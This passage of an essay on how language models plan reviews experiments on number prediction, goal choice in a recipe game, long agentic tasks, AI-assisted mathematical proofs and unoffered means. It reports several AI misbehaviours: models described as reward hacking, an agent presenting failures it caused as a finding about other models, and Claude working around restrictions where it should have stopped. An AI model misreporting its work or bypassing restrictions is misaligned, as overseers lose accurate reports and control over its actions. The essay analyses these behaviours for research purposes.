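The researchers tested this on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. In one experiment, each model wrote 69 sequences of 60 guesses at the heights of random British adults. The researchers used the model's activations to predict the number eight tokens later. These predictions improved as the sequences grew longer, eventually accounting for nearly 80 per cent of the variation in Llama's numbers and almost all of it in Qwen's. Yan and colleagues interpret this as a plan becoming stable. But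 Hanna and Ameisen's warning about decoding future words also applies here. The models always chose the most probable token, so they may have fallen into repeating patterns, which would make later numbers predictable without any plan.

The other experiment tested for an early bias. Each model received 64 numbers drawn from a bell curve and had to continue the series. When the true average was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9. When Llama instead continued from 64 numbers it had generated itself, its first new number averaged 9.4. Llama's results fit the theory well, but Qwen showed less bias to begin with, and none of its seven comparisons between the two conditions was statistically significant.

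If the account is right, these models differ from an optimal planner. An optimal planner would revise its plan on learning something new about the world, but rereading its own words would teach it nothing, because it could have worked out in advance what it was going to write.

### Choosing which goal to pursue

In all these experiments the researchers set the task, but Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let players choose their own goals in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*. Their game had six potions, each made from two or four ingredients in the right order. On each of 144 rounds, the player picked a potion, guessed its recipe and found out whether the guess was right. A surprise test on all the recipes followed. The researchers had not offered the players anything for learning the recipes. They compared 175 people with 50 runs each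 of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur, the model fitted to results from psychological experiments.

People were right on 40 per cent of rounds while they were choosing freely, and on 64 per cent of the test. They gradually worked out different recipes and then often rehearsed them in rotation. To measure how evenly players spread their choices, the researchers used entropy:

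H = −Σ<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub> × ln p<sub>i</sub>

where p<sub>i</sub> is the share of rounds spent on potion i. It is 0 for someone who always picks the same potion and 1.79 for someone who picks all six equally often. People averaged 1.67.

GPT-5 and Qwen3 succeeded more often than people during the free rounds, but did much worse on the test of the six recipes. They preferred the two-ingredient potions and tended to keep using a recipe once it worked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Centaur did poorly throughout. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices were the most like people's, and it was almost perfect on the test, but its runs varied much less than people do.

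Molinaro and colleagues describe the behaviour of GPT-5 and Qwen3 as reward hacking, which usually means earning a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The label is debatable, because the only feedback was whether each potion had worked. If the goal is to get as many successes as possible, repeating a known recipe is the best plan, and the people who kept exploring planned worse. The models may therefore have differed from people in their goal rather than in how well they planned. Either way, the models would have predicted people's choices poorly.

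GPT-5 ran at its lowest reasoning setting. Telling it to think step by step reduced its drop on the test somewhat but barely changed which potions it chose. Telling models to act like the student participants had little effect. The later GPT-5.4 played the same on-screen version as people and still didn't match them. These results are too old to describe the newest models, but they show that a model can be highly successful at a task while exploring very little.

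Centaur's result is more surprising because the model was trained on people's choices. The result may have arisen because Centaur was trained to predict a person's next choice from that person's earlier ones. Here it had to continue from its own choices, so a small departure from human behaviour could lead to larger ones.

### Long tasks and unused resources

It would be very hard to maintain now, as some researchers did in 2024, that language models cannot plan at all. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, where a system has to explore unfamiliar environments and work out how to succeed in them. The model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of the levels. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, OpenAI reports a score of 72.6 per cent at about 40 minutes a task, compared with 65.7 per cent at about 75 minutes for the earlier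 GPT-5.6 Sol.

According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, an Anthropic engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents, which wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days, and the system starts up on a laptop. The planning covered a far longer stretch of work than a rhyming couplet, but the subagents were sharing the work on one operating system rather than comparing 1,000 different designs.

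Results are weaker on everyday work. The best score on AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, was 53.9 per cent. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that AI systems inside those companies complete much shorter tasks than benchmark results suggested. It attributes the gap partly to benchmarks favouring tasks that a program can mark, which are less messy than real work.

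The research group Epoch AI tested this by giving models tasks from its own work and marking the results as it would an employee's. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in October, in *We tried to automate Epoch*, that the two leading models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on open-ended ones. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 per cent of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

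*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference could help explain why they relied on first attempts, because a planner that overrates what it already has will see little to gain from looking further and will stop early however much time remains.

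*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a more direct test of how agents use their resources. In two cases, agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the main question of an unpublished paper. The papers' authors rejected both results. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but quickly abandoned them based on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course. Both finished with hours to spare and more than half of one budget unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it.

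The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. There were also only two cases. But whatever the reviewers preferred, the agents stopped with budget unspent. An optimal planner would do that only if it expected nothing useful from further work, and these agents' own reviews had already identified many of the weaknesses that the authors later criticised. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, also concludes that it can't, based on early evidence from another test, InnovationEval.

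### Solving a famous problem without trying everything

The same generation of systems that settles for its first idea when planning a research project has also solved problems that mathematicians had long failed to solve. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, mentions in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* a proof made with Claude and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, from the same newsletter, says that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

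The ability is less strange if it comes from good judgement and not from checking every possibility. Suppose a proof takes 30 steps and each step has 1,000 options. No computer could try all 10<sup>90</sup> sequences. But if a solver picks the right step 80 per cent of the time, a single attempt succeeds with probability 0.8<sup>30</sup>, or about once in 800. With 3,000 independent attempts, which contain at most 90,000 steps, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 98 per cent. The solver can therefore find a proof that nobody knew while trying only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

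In this example, a solver that picks the right step 90 per cent of the time succeeds in one attempt in 24. Better judgement can therefore greatly improve results with less search, so the difficulty of a problem is a poor measure of how many options the solver compared.

The example also depends on Lean, which can check whether a proof is correct. With a reliable check, a system can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that works. A research plan or a chart has no such check, and a system gains little from making more attempts if it can't tell which are better. This may be why mathematics has advanced so much faster than the open-ended work in Epoch AI's tests. If someone finds a dependable way to judge results in other fields, these systems could come to search much more widely there too.

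### When a system finds a means that nobody offered

Thinking of options is harder than choosing from a list, so a system that finds a means nobody mentioned has done something the chess and Sokoban networks can't. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, from One Useful Thing, describes an example much like the tenant's problem. Its author told Fable 5.2 to start a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers which park and water projects local governments are planning before they go out to bid. It read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to produce the first issues.

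This is means-end reasoning, with a wider search than most people would manage in an evening. It is some evidence that the model can pass the test of finding new means. But 22 ideas are a tiny fraction of the possible businesses, and many of the others may have been better. The idea may also have been new only to the person who asked, since a model that has read about thousands of businesses can combine two that the person has never heard of.

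Sometimes a model uses a method that it wasn't offered and that its designers wanted to exclude. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had often worked around a restriction where it should have stopped. Such behaviour is worrying whatever kind of planning produces it, because a system can find a harmful option without comparing every option. But it is ambiguous evidence about planning. A bounded planner whose usual route is blocked will try the next option it thinks of, and may take the first one that works. An optimal planner would stop at the restriction if its goal counted breaking it as a serious enough loss. A workaround may therefore be better evidence of what the system values than of how widely it searched.

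Training is another possible source, since a system can repeat a trick out of something like habit after outcome-based training has rewarded it many times. Rare behaviour can also seem common when a system does enough work. An agent that thinks of a certain shortcut once in 1,000 tasks will use it about 1,000 times in a million tasks, and someone who hears only about those cases could easily conclude that it looks for shortcuts everywhere.

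A more informative test would allow both an ordinary method and an unusual one, but make the unusual one better. Suppose the ordinary method earns 80 points and the unusual one earns 100. An optimal planner always uses the unusual method, while a satisficer that accepts anything above 70 uses the ordinary one without looking further. Researchers could vary which unusual method is best from task to task, so that a trick learned in training would not be enough, and measure how often the system still finds the best one.
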